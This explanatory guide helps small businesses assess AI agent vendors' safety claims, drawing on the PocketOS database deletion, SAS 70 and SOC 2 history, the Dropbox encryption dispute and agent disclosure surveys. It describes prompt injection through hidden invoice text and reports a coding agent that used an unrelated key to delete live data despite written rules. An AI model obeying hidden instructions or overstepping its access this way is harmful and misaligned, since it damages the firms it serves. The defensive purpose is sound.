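# How small businesses can judge the safety claims of AI agent vendors

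## What AI agents do and why small firms struggle to check them

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through other programs, such as sending mail or changing records, with limited human involvement. A language model only produces text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent runs the model in a loop. The model receives a goal ("prepare this week's supplier payments") and a list of programs it can call, then generates a request to one of them, such as a search of the inbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the model generates a message that the job is done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it works without continuous input, breaks a broad goal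 into steps, changes things outside the conversation and copes with loosely worded instructions.

When an agent misreads an invoice, a wrong figure goes into the payment run, whereas the same mistake by a chatbot only gives somebody a wrong sentence to read.

For example, a firm of 12 people might consider an agent that costs $100 a month. The agent would read the firm's inbox, pick out the invoices and prepare supplier payments for the office manager to approve. Nobody at the firm works in IT security. The vendor describes the product as secure on its website, and the firm wants to know how much it can rely on that claim.

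At least four parties shape what this agent does. A model developer trains the underlying language model. The agent vendor writes the standing instructions, chooses which programs the model can call and adds its own checks. The connected services (the mail host, the accounting program, the bank) determine what a logged-in program can do. The buyer sets the permissions, which define the accounts and data the agent may use and the actions it may take. Almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a vendor charging $100 a month very probably rents its model too. If so, its promises about "our AI" partly concern a model that it did not make and cannot fully inspect.

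### How an agent can harm the firm

The least familiar danger is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in an email, web page or file for instructions. This works because the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Anyone who knows the 12-person firm's address can write to its inbox, so an attacker needs no password. An attacker could send an invoice with white text on a white background stating that a supplier's bank details have changed and that the record needs updating before payment. *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a Cyber Readiness Institute guide for small businesses, gives a similar example in which a hidden command on a web page makes an agent email the firm's contact list to an outsider.

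An agent can make mistakes even when no one is attacking it. It may enter the same invoice twice or confuse two suppliers with similar names. The office manager's approval guards against these mistakes only to the extent that the manager checks each payment, and someone who has just approved forty correct payments may not check the next one carefully.

Excessive permissions make both problems worse. The agent has to read invoices and draft entries to prepare payments. It doesn't need to release money, delete mail or open the payroll folder, but if it uses the owner's login, it can do whatever the owner can. The Cyber Readiness Institute therefore advises giving each agent its own identity and the narrowest access the task allows.

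Data can also leak in ordinary use. The agent moves information between programs automatically, and the institute warns that customer details may reach an outside service without leaving a record. A breach at the vendor could expose many firms at once, because the vendor holds digital keys to all its customers' inboxes. An intruder who steals those keys can read and send whatever the agent could.

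### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings of car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing gives the date as 24 April. Cursor supplied the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, a model trained by Anthropic. A hosting company called Railway stored the data. PocketOS had set the agent up with written safety rules in its project settings.

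In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent doing a routine job on a test copy of the company's system. The agent ran into a login mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single delete command. By Crane's count, the live data was gone within nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

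Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirmed the central facts. The key carried the widest access Railway offers, and the command took effect at once, although anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a key's access. Abdelwahab answers that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Neither writer is neutral, since Crane wrote before the recovery and had already contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab was defending an employer's product.

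Crane also published a passage in which the agent, when asked why it had deleted the data, listed the safety rules it had broken. That passage is weak evidence of why it did so, since a model asked to explain an action will give a plausible answer whatever the real cause. The episode does show that written rules were in place and did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to the model and that reliable limits have to be built into the connected services, which is where Railway made its repair.

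### Company security and agent behaviour

Neither account involves an intruder. The key was genuine, and Railway's system accepted the command as it would have accepted one from a person. The case therefore concerns agent behaviour, which is what the agent does with the access it has, including when it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Buyers need to distinguish this throughout from company security, which is how well the vendor protects its own systems and its customers' data.

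A breach at the vendor is a failure of company security, while prompt injection and mistaken payments are problems of agent behaviour. A leak can be either. Evidence that a vendor handles one well is weak evidence that it handles the other well. An auditor may confirm that a vendor promptly removes the access of staff who leave, but this does not show whether its agent will follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. Likewise, a well-behaved agent does little to protect customers if the vendor leaves their keys on an open server.

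People easily confuse a vendor's security compliance with the safety of its agent's behaviour, and so do some who advise small firms. In its tips for choosing an agent provider, the Cyber Readiness Institute tells readers to look for a SOC 2 Type II report, which it calls the "gold standard". A SOC 2 report is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's description of its controls, the rules and safeguards that an auditor can examine. The institute's checklist also includes questions about agent behaviour, such as what the provider does to prevent prompt injection. But it doesn't explain how to tell a good answer from a bad one, so a hurried reader will probably remember the SOC 2 report instead. Staufer and colleagues found that many sellers of business agents define safety mainly as compliance and data security, which encourages the same confusion.

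### Why the buyer cannot see quality

George Akerlof described the underlying economic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car, but the buyer does not. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls again.

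Invented figures can show how this would work for agents. Suppose a careful vendor, who tests its agent and limits what it can do, spends $95 a month on each customer, and a careless one spends $60. Buyers would pay $120 a month for the careful product and $65 for the careless one if they could tell them apart. They can't, and half the vendors are of each kind, so a sensible buyer offers the average of the two prices, $92.50. That doesn't cover the careful vendor's costs, so it leaves the market or stops testing. Buyers come to expect the careless product, and the price settles at $65 or below. Nobody sells the careful product, even though buyers would have paid more than it costs to provide.

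Agents fit this model imperfectly, because Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell. A vendor that has never tested its agent against prompt injection does not know how well the agent would resist it. This probably makes the problem worse, since a vendor that cannot charge more for a safe agent has little reason to find out whether its agent is safe.

The buyer of a used car eventually learns how good it is. Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, a term from Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Repairs are the usual example, because a customer whose car now runs still cannot tell whether it needed the new part. With a payments agent, the office manager will know within a month whether it saves time and reads ordinary invoices correctly. But the firm cannot tell from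 a year without incidents whether the agent can resist attacks, because a fragile agent may simply not have been attacked.

When attacks are rare, a year without an incident is weak evidence that an agent is robust. Suppose a firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be robust, meaning it never obeys a hidden instruction, or fragile, meaning it obeys half of them. If the chance of one such attack during the year is 4%, a fragile agent has a 98% chance of getting through the year without harm. After a year with no incident, the firm's confidence that its agent is robust should rise from 50% to only about 50.5%.

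A buyer may learn little even from a failure. A leak can go unnoticed, and after an obvious disaster the parties may disagree about where the fault lay, as Crane and Railway did.

Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. Small buyers rely heavily on brand names. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 38% of businesses did not treat security as a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies. Another 12% did not consider it at all, and 22% considered it to a large extent. Relying on a known name is sensible where bad experiences damage a vendor's reputation. It protects less well against faults that customers seldom notice, and many agent vendors are too new to be well known.

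### Small firms as buyers

Estimates of how many small firms use AI differ by a factor of three or more. The highest is 66% of US small businesses, from *Empowering Small Business* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) puts the figure at 46% of firms with fewer than 500 employees, though the regional Federal Reserve Banks did not draw a random sample for it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17% and 20% for all businesses, and below 20% for firms with four or fewer employees. Much of the gap is probably because the Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks, while the Reserve Banks also count use by individual employees. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses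 with up to nine staff used AI, compared with about 35% of those with ten or more.

Most business use of AI does not involve agents. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the most common use of generative AI at work in US firms was writing or editing, at 85%. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, which is about one business in a hundred overall. Technopolis, which carried out the research with IFF Research, surveyed the businesses between February and May 2025. That is a long time ago for this technology, so the share today is probably well above 1%, but it is hard to say by how much.

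Between August and December 2025, DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security at each of 2,112 British businesses. In small businesses, those with 10 to 49 staff, that person was most often a general office manager (26%), and very few had a dedicated IT role. Although 64% of small businesses used an external security provider, only 22% of small businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses and 12% of those with fewer than ten staff. Among businesses of all sizes that were using AI or considering it, 24% had any security practice in place for its risks.

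Businesses sometimes buy a product despite noticing a security weakness. In an interview for DSIT, a manager at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business recalled pointing out, during the setup of a new customer-records system, that it did not support multi-factor login, but the business still adopted it.

The cost of checking is another obstacle for the 12-person firm. The agent costs $1,200 a year, and a few days of a security consultant's time could easily cost more. A large customer can spread the cost of a review over thousands of users and can threaten to leave. The small firm lacks that leverage, although a single misdirected supplier payment might cost it many times the subscription.

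A small firm therefore has to rely on evidence that already exists or that it can get by asking. It can read the vendor's website and policies for free, and perhaps a system card, which is a developer's published report on how it tested a model or agent and what it found. It can send the vendor written questions or ask for answers already prepared for other customers. It can also request a SOC 2 report, or a certificate that the vendor meets a published standard such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI. It can look for test results, especially the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. It can also run a small trial of its own with made-up invoices. The contract sets out what the vendor will pay if something goes wrong, and the firm's insurer can explain what the firm's policy would cover. Court records and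 regulators' announcements may show whether anyone has already challenged the vendor's claims.

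## What vendors say about themselves, from early cloud services to AI agents

The vendor's website is free to read, so the 12-person firm will probably start there. Much of its language will be older than AI agents. In the 2000s, companies began renting out software over the internet, which they called "software as a service", and had to persuade customers to keep their accounts and files on somebody else's computers. Agent vendors still use the phrases and badges of that period, and have kept the habit of exaggerating what they mean.

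### An accounting report used as a security certificate

The first of these badges was SAS 70 (Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote for a narrow purpose. When a company hands its payroll to an outside processor, the processor's figures end up in the company's books, and the company's auditor needs to know whether to rely on them. Under SAS 70, another auditor examined the processor and reported on the controls that could affect those figures. A Type I report described the controls, and a Type II report also gave an opinion on whether they had worked over a set period.

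Sales staff also used SAS 70 reports to reassure prospective customers. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* describes how providers learned on sales calls that security was customers' main worry, and that a SAS 70 report was something they could show in response. In 2010, David McCann collected examples of such marketing for the finance magazine CFO. NetSuite, which sold accounting software, said on its website that its SAS 70 "certification" meant customer data was "always backed up and safely stored". Dan Schroeder, an auditor who specialised in these reports, objected that no auditor uses a word like "always" and that auditors expressly make no promises about the future in their opinion letters. When McCann asked NetSuite about the wording, the company quickly replaced it with a statement that it had been through an in-depth audit, which Schroeder accepted as accurate.

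The research firm Gartner was blunter in a July 2010 press release, which InsuranceNewsNet carried as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security*. Its analyst Jay Heiser said that a Type II report proved only that a provider was effectively performing "those controls that they paid the auditing firm to evaluate". Gartner considered a Type II report very good evidence that the controls it covered had worked, because the auditor examined them over a period rather than on a single day. But the report could leave out controls that mattered to a customer, while the advertising implied that everything was in order. The audit firm PwC told its clients that SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a test.

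Buyers could hardly catch this themselves, because providers were supposed to share the report only with existing customers and those customers' auditors. A prospective customer saw the word "certified" but not the document behind it. Auditors understood the problem, and some complained, but Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told McCann that auditors were partly complicit because their business depended on keeping audits narrow. It took a journalist to get NetSuite to change its wording.

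In June 2011, the AICPA retired SAS 70 and introduced three kinds of report on "service organization controls", or SOC. SOC 1 kept SAS 70's narrow focus on financial records. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and SOC 3 covers the same subjects in a report that a company may publish. Buyers could now ask for a report on the right subject, but McCann had warned in CFO that nothing would stop vendors from exaggerating the new reports too.

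On 5 August 2011, Eran Feigenbaum, Google's director of security for business products, announced in *Security First* that Google was one of the first large cloud providers "to be certified for compliance" with the new audit standards. The US standard was the one behind SOC 1, which concerns financial records. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of software companies now sell help with SOC reports, and some still promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although accountants never use that term in a SOC 2 examination.

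### The Dropbox dispute

A phrase such as "bank-grade encryption" suggests that the product meets an existing standard. But banks use many methods and the phrase doesn't specify any of them, so no test could prove it false. In 2011 Dropbox, a file storage service with more than 25 million users, said it used "the same secure methods as banks and the military". Dropbox was much more specific elsewhere on the same help page, where it said that all files were encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher, and were "inaccessible without your account password".

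Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, challenged that sentence in an April 2011 post that the digital rights group EFF keeps online. Dropbox saved space by storing only one copy of a file that several users had uploaded. Another researcher, Ashkan Soltani, confirmed this in a few minutes by measuring the traffic leaving a computer. Uploading a new 6.8-megabyte file produced 7.4 megabytes of traffic, while uploading a 6.4-megabyte file already in another person's account produced 16 kilobytes, about a four-hundredth of the file's size. Dropbox had evidently recognised the second file and skipped the upload. Soghoian argued that the company could do this only if it held the keys to everyone's files.

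Several readers of the post found a gap in that argument. A service can spot duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of files, without being able to open the files themselves. Soltani's measurement therefore showed that Dropbox matched files between accounts, but not that its staff could read them. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who worked on another storage system, pointed to evidence that needed no equipment. A user who forgot the password could reset it and get the files back, so Dropbox had to be able to open the files without the password.

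Dropbox (2011) confirmed on 21 April that it managed its users' encryption keys, which features such as file previews required. Soghoian complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on 11 May. By then, according to *Complaint to FTC Alleges Cloud Service Dropbox Fails to Sync Security*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, Dropbox had allegedly changed its site from saying that employees "aren't able to access user files" to saying that they "are prohibited from viewing the content". The change replaced a claimed technical limit, which an outsider can disprove by finding a way around it, with a staff rule, and only someone inside the company can tell whether staff obey it.

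Dropbox called the complaint "without merit", Gizmodo reported. It also argued that it had been writing for ordinary users, and that a security professional could draw the wrong conclusion from its sentence about passwords. That defence is hard to accept, because an ordinary user would draw the same conclusion and be less likely to notice the mistake.

Dropbox got into trouble for its specific claim, while the one about banks and the military was too vague to challenge. A vendor's lawyers will notice this too, which is one reason sales pages drift towards phrases that mean little. It is also a reason to give a vendor some credit for making a definite claim, since doing so is a risk.

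### Shared responsibility and the trust page

Cloud companies also began to publish a division of duties called "shared responsibility". The provider looks after the buildings, machines and network, while the customer looks after its own passwords and settings and decides who may log in. This makes sense, because a hosting company can't know which of a customer's staff should see the payroll. Buyers misread it when they assume that the provider's audit report covers both halves.

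The PocketOS deletion fell close to the line between the customer's responsibilities and the provider's. Customers are normally responsible for looking after their keys, but only Railway could delay deletions, as it later did. A provider can therefore call something the customer's responsibility even when only the provider can make it safe.

Agent vendors have extended the idea to prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered safeguards as optional modules and gave little information about any built-in protection. PromptArmor, a security company, objects that AI vendors are passing the job of avoiding prompt injection to users while courting less technical users who may not understand the risk. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such worries, but its objection applies to the 12-person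 firm. The firm's office manager can limit what the agent may touch and insist on approving payments, but nobody there can make the underlying model better at ignoring white text in an invoice. The firm can at least check the setup guide and the contract to see which protections customers must switch on themselves.

Vendors usually gather these claims on a trust page, a part of the website about security and compliance. Google's 2011 announcement already linked to one and to a video tour of a data centre. Many newer trust pages consist mostly of badges.

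In April 2026, HubSpot, whose sales and marketing software is popular with small firms, listed 14 AI agents on its *Breeze Agents* trust page. All had the same three labels: "NIST AI RMF", "OWASP LLM Top 10" and "OWASP LLM AI Checklist". The first is voluntary guidance on managing AI risks from a US standards agency. The other two, both from a nonprofit security group, are a list of common weaknesses in software built on language models and a checklist for organisations that use such software. None of the three is a test that a product can pass. The agent that answers customers' questions has the same labels as the one that suggests blog topics, although a mistake in answering a customer could do far more damage.

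The labels do refer to specific measures, and some are worth having. HubSpot, for example, states that the model retains no data and that no customer data goes into training third-party models. An outsider cannot observe either directly, but both are specific enough for a buyer to look for in the contract. However, these measures concern data handling and do not affect whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction.

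### What 30 agent developers disclose

One vendor's trust page may be more or less detailed than most, and researchers have tried to measure what is normal. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, was the first public database of deployed agents. It covered 67 agents and found ample information about what they could do but little about safety.

For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to list 95 candidates, then kept 30. Each had to meet the definition of an agent given earlier and be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it had attracted 10,000 searches or 20,000 "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of major AI companies, such as the signatories of an international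 safety pledge. The final set had 12 chat products, five agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 "enterprise" platforms for automating business tasks.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, on subjects from price and legal ownership to emergency stops. At least one other person reviewed every entry. They relied on public information up to 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. On 12 December they sent each company its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and the companies behind just four of the agents sent substantive comments. The holidays may partly explain the low response rate.

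Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: safeguards, containment, the risks the developer evaluated, its own test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Empty | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
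| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% |

By contrast, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields (about 8%) were empty, so the companies were able to document their products when they wanted to.

The 56% includes empty fields for known incidents, which may only mean that no incidents had come to light. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, so up to 22 of the blanks could be of this kind. Without that field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 fields were empty, or 54%, which is close to the original figure.

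Test results were especially scarce, so a small buyer is far more likely to find a compliance certificate than a test result. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on testing by third parties. But 25 had at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security.

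Only four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues say only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product have one. Claude Code was the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields, but its entry for internal safety tests refers to the card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model it can run on. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the programs it can call, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

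Neither an empty field nor a full one shows whether an agent is safe. A developer may test thoroughly but publish nothing, perhaps because it fears helping attackers or because no customer has asked. When a developer does publish information, the Index records that it exists but does not grade it, and the average entry is 14 words long.

The sample also differs from what many small firms buy. It favours large companies and excludes agents built for a single field, so a $100 agent that only handles invoices would not have qualified. Smaller vendors seem likely to disclose less than these 30, because writing a system card takes staff and money, but the Index has no data on this. The figures are also almost a year old. The conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index*, from June 2026, repeats the count of 135 empty fields without updating it.

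### The case of HubSpot Breeze

Of the three products Staufer and colleagues described in detail, Breeze is the closest to something the 12-person firm might buy. A customer builds an agent by filling in a template, without programming. By default, a person has to approve the agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. The researchers found no documented way to stop an agent that was already running.

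HubSpot disclosed that it protects the model with PurpleLlama, a set of free safety tools from Meta. It listed compliance with SOC 2 and with European and US privacy rules. It also said that a firm called PacketLabs had carried out penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. According to the paper, HubSpot gave neither the method nor the results, so a buyer could not learn what the testers tried or whether they succeeded.

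Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use it, and customers cannot inspect the model, so each lacks information needed to judge the agent's safety. HubSpot leaves much of the work of adding safeguards to the customer.

Adversa AI's later profile, *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, cites documents in which HubSpot describes its models and lists prompt injection among the subjects of its adversarial testing. The profile also reports that the PacketLabs test found low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection, citing the Index's online entry for the second point. If accurate, this goes beyond what the paper found, but it is second-hand and comes from a company that sells AI security. The profile is also inconsistent, giving Breeze an overall risk score of 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another.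 A buyer concerned about prompt injection should ask HubSpot for the PacketLabs report, including any findings on the subject.

The software review site G2 went further and tested the product itself. The November 2026 version of G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports four runs of 50 customer-service tasks with simulated customers. The agent passed an average of 18.5 of the 50 tasks per run. A language model separately graded its answers at 83% for accuracy and 69% for following the company's policies. In one task that it passed, the agent explained how to recover a login without first checking the customer's identity, which the rules required. The advice was harmless, but the same lapse could matter if someone asked to change an address.

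G2 tested the agent with its own support rules, so a firm with simpler needs might see better results. It did not try to attack the agent, so the test covers ordinary mistakes but not resistance to hidden instructions. But unlike HubSpot with its badges, G2 has published some of the conversations and the grader's reasons, so readers can check whether the marking was fair.

### Sorting a sales page

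Someone without technical training can sort most of a sales page by asking two questions about each sentence. The first is whether the sentence is about the agent or something else, such as the vendor's own security or the underlying model. The second is what a person outside the vendor could observe that would prove it false. A sentence about the agent is a checkable fact if the second question has an answer, and a vague assurance if it doesn't. Sentences about other things belong in a third category, even when they are true.

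Here is how this might work on an invented page for the $100 invoice agent.

| Sentence on the page | Where it belongs | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank-grade AI you can trust" | Vague assurance | Ignore it |
| "SOC 2 Type II compliant" | Something else: company security | Ask for the report |
| "Runs on a leading model with extensive safety testing" | Something else: the model | Ask whether anyone has tested the finished agent |
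| "We never train AI on your invoices" | Something else: data handling | Look for the same promise in the contract |
| "Our agent is aligned with the NIST AI framework" | Vague assurance | Ask what the vendor changed in the agent as a result |
| "Blocks 99% of prompt injection attacks" | Vague assurance until the vendor supplies the test | Ask who ran the attacks, which ones and when |
| "Every payment waits for your approval" | Checkable fact | Try it with made-up invoices and look for settings that skip approval |
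| "The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details" | Checkable fact | Look at the permissions it has in the accounting program |

Only two of the eight sentences state facts about the agent that the office manager could check, probably both in an afternoon. The last one is the most valuable. It is false if the accounting program shows that the agent has permission to edit supplier records, whatever instructions the vendor has given the model. A hidden instruction in an invoice cannot make the agent change the details if it has no such permission and no other login to use.

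When a vendor says its agent "cannot" do something, it may mean that the program blocks the action, or only that the vendor has told the model not to do it. Dropbox was unclear about a similar difference in 2011, and PocketOS found that written rules can offer little protection. The firm should ask which the vendor means.

A trial of the approval step is less conclusive. It disproves the claim if even one payment goes through without a click, but if twenty payments all wait for approval, there may still be an exception in a setting that the trial didn't cover. In Breeze, the exception is the agent that starts automatically, so it is sensible to check for the same exception in other products.

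Without the list of attacks, nobody outside the vendor can repeat the test behind the 99% figure or judge whether the attacks were difficult. The figure is easy to mistake for a checkable claim because it is a number.

The claims about other things still matter, especially those about company security, but the firm should not accept a SOC 2 report as an answer to a question about hidden instructions.

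The firm can send its remaining questions to the vendor in a single email. NetSuite corrected its website after one enquiry, although that enquiry came from a magazine, and a customer paying $100 a month may wait longer. Before writing, the firm should save a dated copy of the page, because the vendor may change it and the firm would need the old wording to show what was promised. Dropbox's lawyer said that the company was revising its security page the day before Soghoian's post came out.

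## Security questionnaires

Before buying, large companies usually send the vendor a security questionnaire rather than rely on its website alone. The questionnaire is a list of written questions about how the vendor protects data and runs its systems. The buyer uses the vendor's answers to decide whether to go ahead and on what conditions. The 12-person firm's email to the vendor would be a short version of this questionnaire.

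Some buyers write their own questions, and others use a standard list from an industry body. *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, by RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute, surveyed 154 people who check vendors for a living. About 17% of their employers used a standard list unchanged, 42% had adapted one and 42% said they had written their own. The researchers suspected that many of the questionnaires in the last group were standard ones edited years before.

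US colleges share a security questionnaire called HECVAT. EDUCAUSE, the association that publishes it, advises vendors in *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* to have whoever knows the product best answer, so several people may need to fill it in. The college's security staff compare the answers with their own policies, ask follow-up questions and request documents. SaltyCloud, which sells software for such reviews, says in its guide *What Is the HECVAT?* that colleges then approve the vendor, approve it with conditions, require fixes first or reject it. Each college sets its own passing score.

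This takes more time than a small firm has. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026*, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on vendor risk, and 63% said one assessment took their team more than 40 hours. If the office manager's time costs $40 an hour, 40 hours would cost $1,600, more than the invoice agent costs in a year.

### The main questionnaires

The SIG (Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire) dates from 2005, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025). Its publisher, Shared Assessments, says companies exchange more than 100,000 of them each year. It has a Lite version for low-risk vendors and a Core version for vendors that hold sensitive data. Mitratech's *The Standard Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire Explained* gives their lengths as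 133 and 810 questions, though the counts change between editions. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* page lists a licence for the new web version at $7,000 a year, almost six times the price of the agent the firm wants to check.

The Cloud Security Alliance launched the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) in October 2010 as a series of "yes or no" questions that customers could put to cloud providers (Cloud Security Alliance, 2010). The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), released in June, is a newer version that covers AI systems and also gives vendors a section to justify their answers and supply evidence.

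MVSP's *Minimum Viable Secure Product* is the shortest of the well-known lists, with 25 basic controls. Google and other companies agreed on these controls because they were tired of long lists. Google (2021) also complained that every buyer had been designing its own requirements, which left vendors trying to satisfy thousands of different ones. Contributors who want to add a control must first ask whether they could consider a vendor secure without it, and MVSP leaves it out if they could.

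| Questionnaire | Length | Intended use | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG Lite | 133 questions | Low-risk vendors | $7,000 a year for the SIG licence |
| SIG Core | 810 questions | Vendors holding sensitive data | Same licence |
| CAIQ | 261 questions | Cloud services | Free |
| AI-CAIQ | Questions matched to CSA's list of AI controls | AI systems | Free |
| HECVAT 4 | 321 questions, 32 of them on AI | Vendors to colleges | Free for colleges; other buyers need permission |
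| Minimum Viable Secure Product | 25 controls | Business software | Free, in the public domain |

Under the permission rule in EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), the 12-person firm can read a HECVAT that a vendor has already completed, but should ask EDUCAUSE for permission before sending out the blank form.

A security questionnaire doesn't help a buyer much if they can't judge the answers. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* warns users that the SIG templates come without correct answers, so they have to decide which answers are wrong. HECVAT includes expected answers and gives the most important questions extra weight, but its results are still meant for a security analyst to read.

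The AI questions in these forms mostly concern data and the underlying model. SaltyCloud says HECVAT's cover subjects such as training data and the transparency of outputs. The AI additions in the newest SIG range from data collection and model training to deployment and bias monitoring, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), written for financial firms, sorts its questions under seven headings, including data privacy, model training and legal compliance. None of the seven is specifically about what an AI system may do with a customer's accounts. ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) is nine pages long and covers subjects such as privacy, copyright, bias and environmental impact. A vendor could answer all these reasonable questions well and still sell an agent that follows instructions hidden in white text in an invoice.

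Even the Minimum Viable Secure Product list mentions prompt injection only as an example of a weakness that vendors should train their developers to prevent. A vendor could meet that requirement without ever testing its own agent against prompt injection. The list is still the best of these for a small buyer to start with, because it is free and short, and a small vendor is more likely to have completed it. It also commits vendors to publishing a self-assessment every year and letting customers test the product on request.

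### Whether buyers believe the answers

Many people who send out security questionnaires distrust the answers. In the 2020 survey, 34% said they believed vendors' answers. Although 81% reported that at least three quarters of their vendors claimed to meet every requirement, only 14% were highly confident that vendors did. These figures are old, and they came from an unusual group. Two thirds of the respondents worked in finance, and many had attended workshops run by RiskRecon, which sells security ratings as another way to judge vendors.

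RiskRecon sponsored a later survey of 112 security professionals, Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024). Only 4%, or four or five people, were highly confident that questionnaire answers matched vendors' actual security. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 34%, because a person can generally believe an answer without being highly confident in it. Panorays, which also sells an alternative to questionnaires, reports in *Are Traditional Vendor Questionnaires Failing Cybersecurity Teams?* that 71% of security chiefs surveyed for 2026 thought traditional questionnaires fell short in capturing real risk.

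The 2026 Ponemon survey is much larger, but its sponsor, ProcessUnity, sells software for assessing vendors. Of the respondents, 53% thought their assessments were effective, although their organisations averaged 12 breaches or security incidents involving vendors in a year. ProcessUnity presents this as a gap between confidence and results. These figures are weak evidence that assessments fail, because nobody knows how many incidents the same organisations would have had without assessments. The results also don't describe small firms, because ProcessUnity counts any organisation with up to 10,000 employees as small.

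All these surveys measure opinion. Judging whether the answers are accurate requires comparing them with an outside check or with what happened later.

US defence contractors provide some evidence, because they must follow government security rules and many of them score their own compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors who applied the rules inconsistently. In one of these, from 2022, it attributed the problems to contracting officers not verifying compliance. MeriTalk (2026) reported on a study of 302 contractors whose average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Perhaps contractors checked their claims more carefully because the Pentagon is introducing outside assessments for some of them.

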